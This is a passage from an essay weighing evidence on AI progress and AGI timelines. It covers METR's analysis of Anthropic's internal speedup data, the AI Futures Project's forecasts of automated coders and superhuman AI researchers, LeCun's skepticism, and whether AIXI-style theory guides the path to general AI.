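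Laboratories also report figures on their own speed. Anthropic reported with its Haiku 5.5 model that its progress had become 1.7 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In informal polls in October, its employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and because individual speedups don't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

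METR also examined Anthropic's internal data. According to Infobae, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful before the report was published, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. Anthropic's staff told METR that they still used the models mainly as assistants.

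If general AI means a system that can learn and perform most cognitive tasks, the evidence since 2012 refutes the claim that there has been no progress towards it. The evidence doesn't refute Deutsch's version of the claim, in which general AI must create explanations and choose its own problems. However, his definition provides no way to measure partial progress, so a lack of visible progress by that standard is weak evidence that none has occurred.

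General AI has not clearly arrived either. A system with a time horizon of a week still fails at half of the tasks that take people a week, and METR's tasks cover only part of what people do. A researcher who could write code quickly but never design a useful experiment would lack much of what the job requires.

### Who expects what now

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the fastest progress. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in forecasts based on time horizons, one being that nobody knows what horizon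 an automated coder would need.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts again after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Such a system would be worth more to a company than a team of the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

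The group checks its own record, which few of the forecasters in Armstrong and Sotala's sample could do. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events with a detailed scenario they had published in 2025. Measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75 per cent. Their earlier scenario was somewhat too fast, and the latest change rests heavily on one redacted report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz also thinks a superhuman AI researcher could arrive in 2027, but he puts the chance below 50 per cent and worries that some people are overreacting.

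Forecasts that rely on the historical record alone are much more cautious. Davidson's central estimate in 2021 was a 20 per cent chance of general AI by 2100, but his method does not consider what existing systems can do. His threshold is also higher than the AI Futures Project's, since an AI could transform AI research and still be worse than people at other cognitive tasks.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, disagrees about the method, arguing that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. His view extends to present programmes the explanation that past ones failed because their ideas were wrong. If he is right, progress on tasks with checkable answers should continue for a while without comparable progress on other tasks. METR's November results are compatible with this, but also with a temporary lag on those other tasks that further training will eliminate.

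### Whether general AI is near, and what leads there

Most of this evidence is about when general AI will arrive and has little bearing on whether Bayesian methods or algorithmic information theory will lead to it. Someone could, without contradiction, believe there is an 80 per cent chance of general AI by 2050 and a 5 per cent chance that anyone will build it by approximating AIXI.

People on both sides confuse AIXI's prospects with those of general AI. Sceptics cite decades of failure against AIXI, but most of the failed projects used other methods. Supporters cite the success of language models, which nobody derived from AIXI. *From AGI to ASI* treats the two separately. It describes four routes from AGI to superintelligence: scaling up, new paradigms, large groups of agents, and AI that improves AI. None of these requires AIXI's formula, although a new paradigm could draw on it.

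The case for the theory as a guide to building general AI would be stronger if someone used it to design a system that matched language models across many unfamiliar tasks at a similar cost. Nobody has done this. The case would also be stronger if researchers used the theory to predict which changes would make a language model more general, before engineers found them by trial and error. Li and Teng's analysis of rare errors is a small step in that direction, though the remedy it supports was already common practice.
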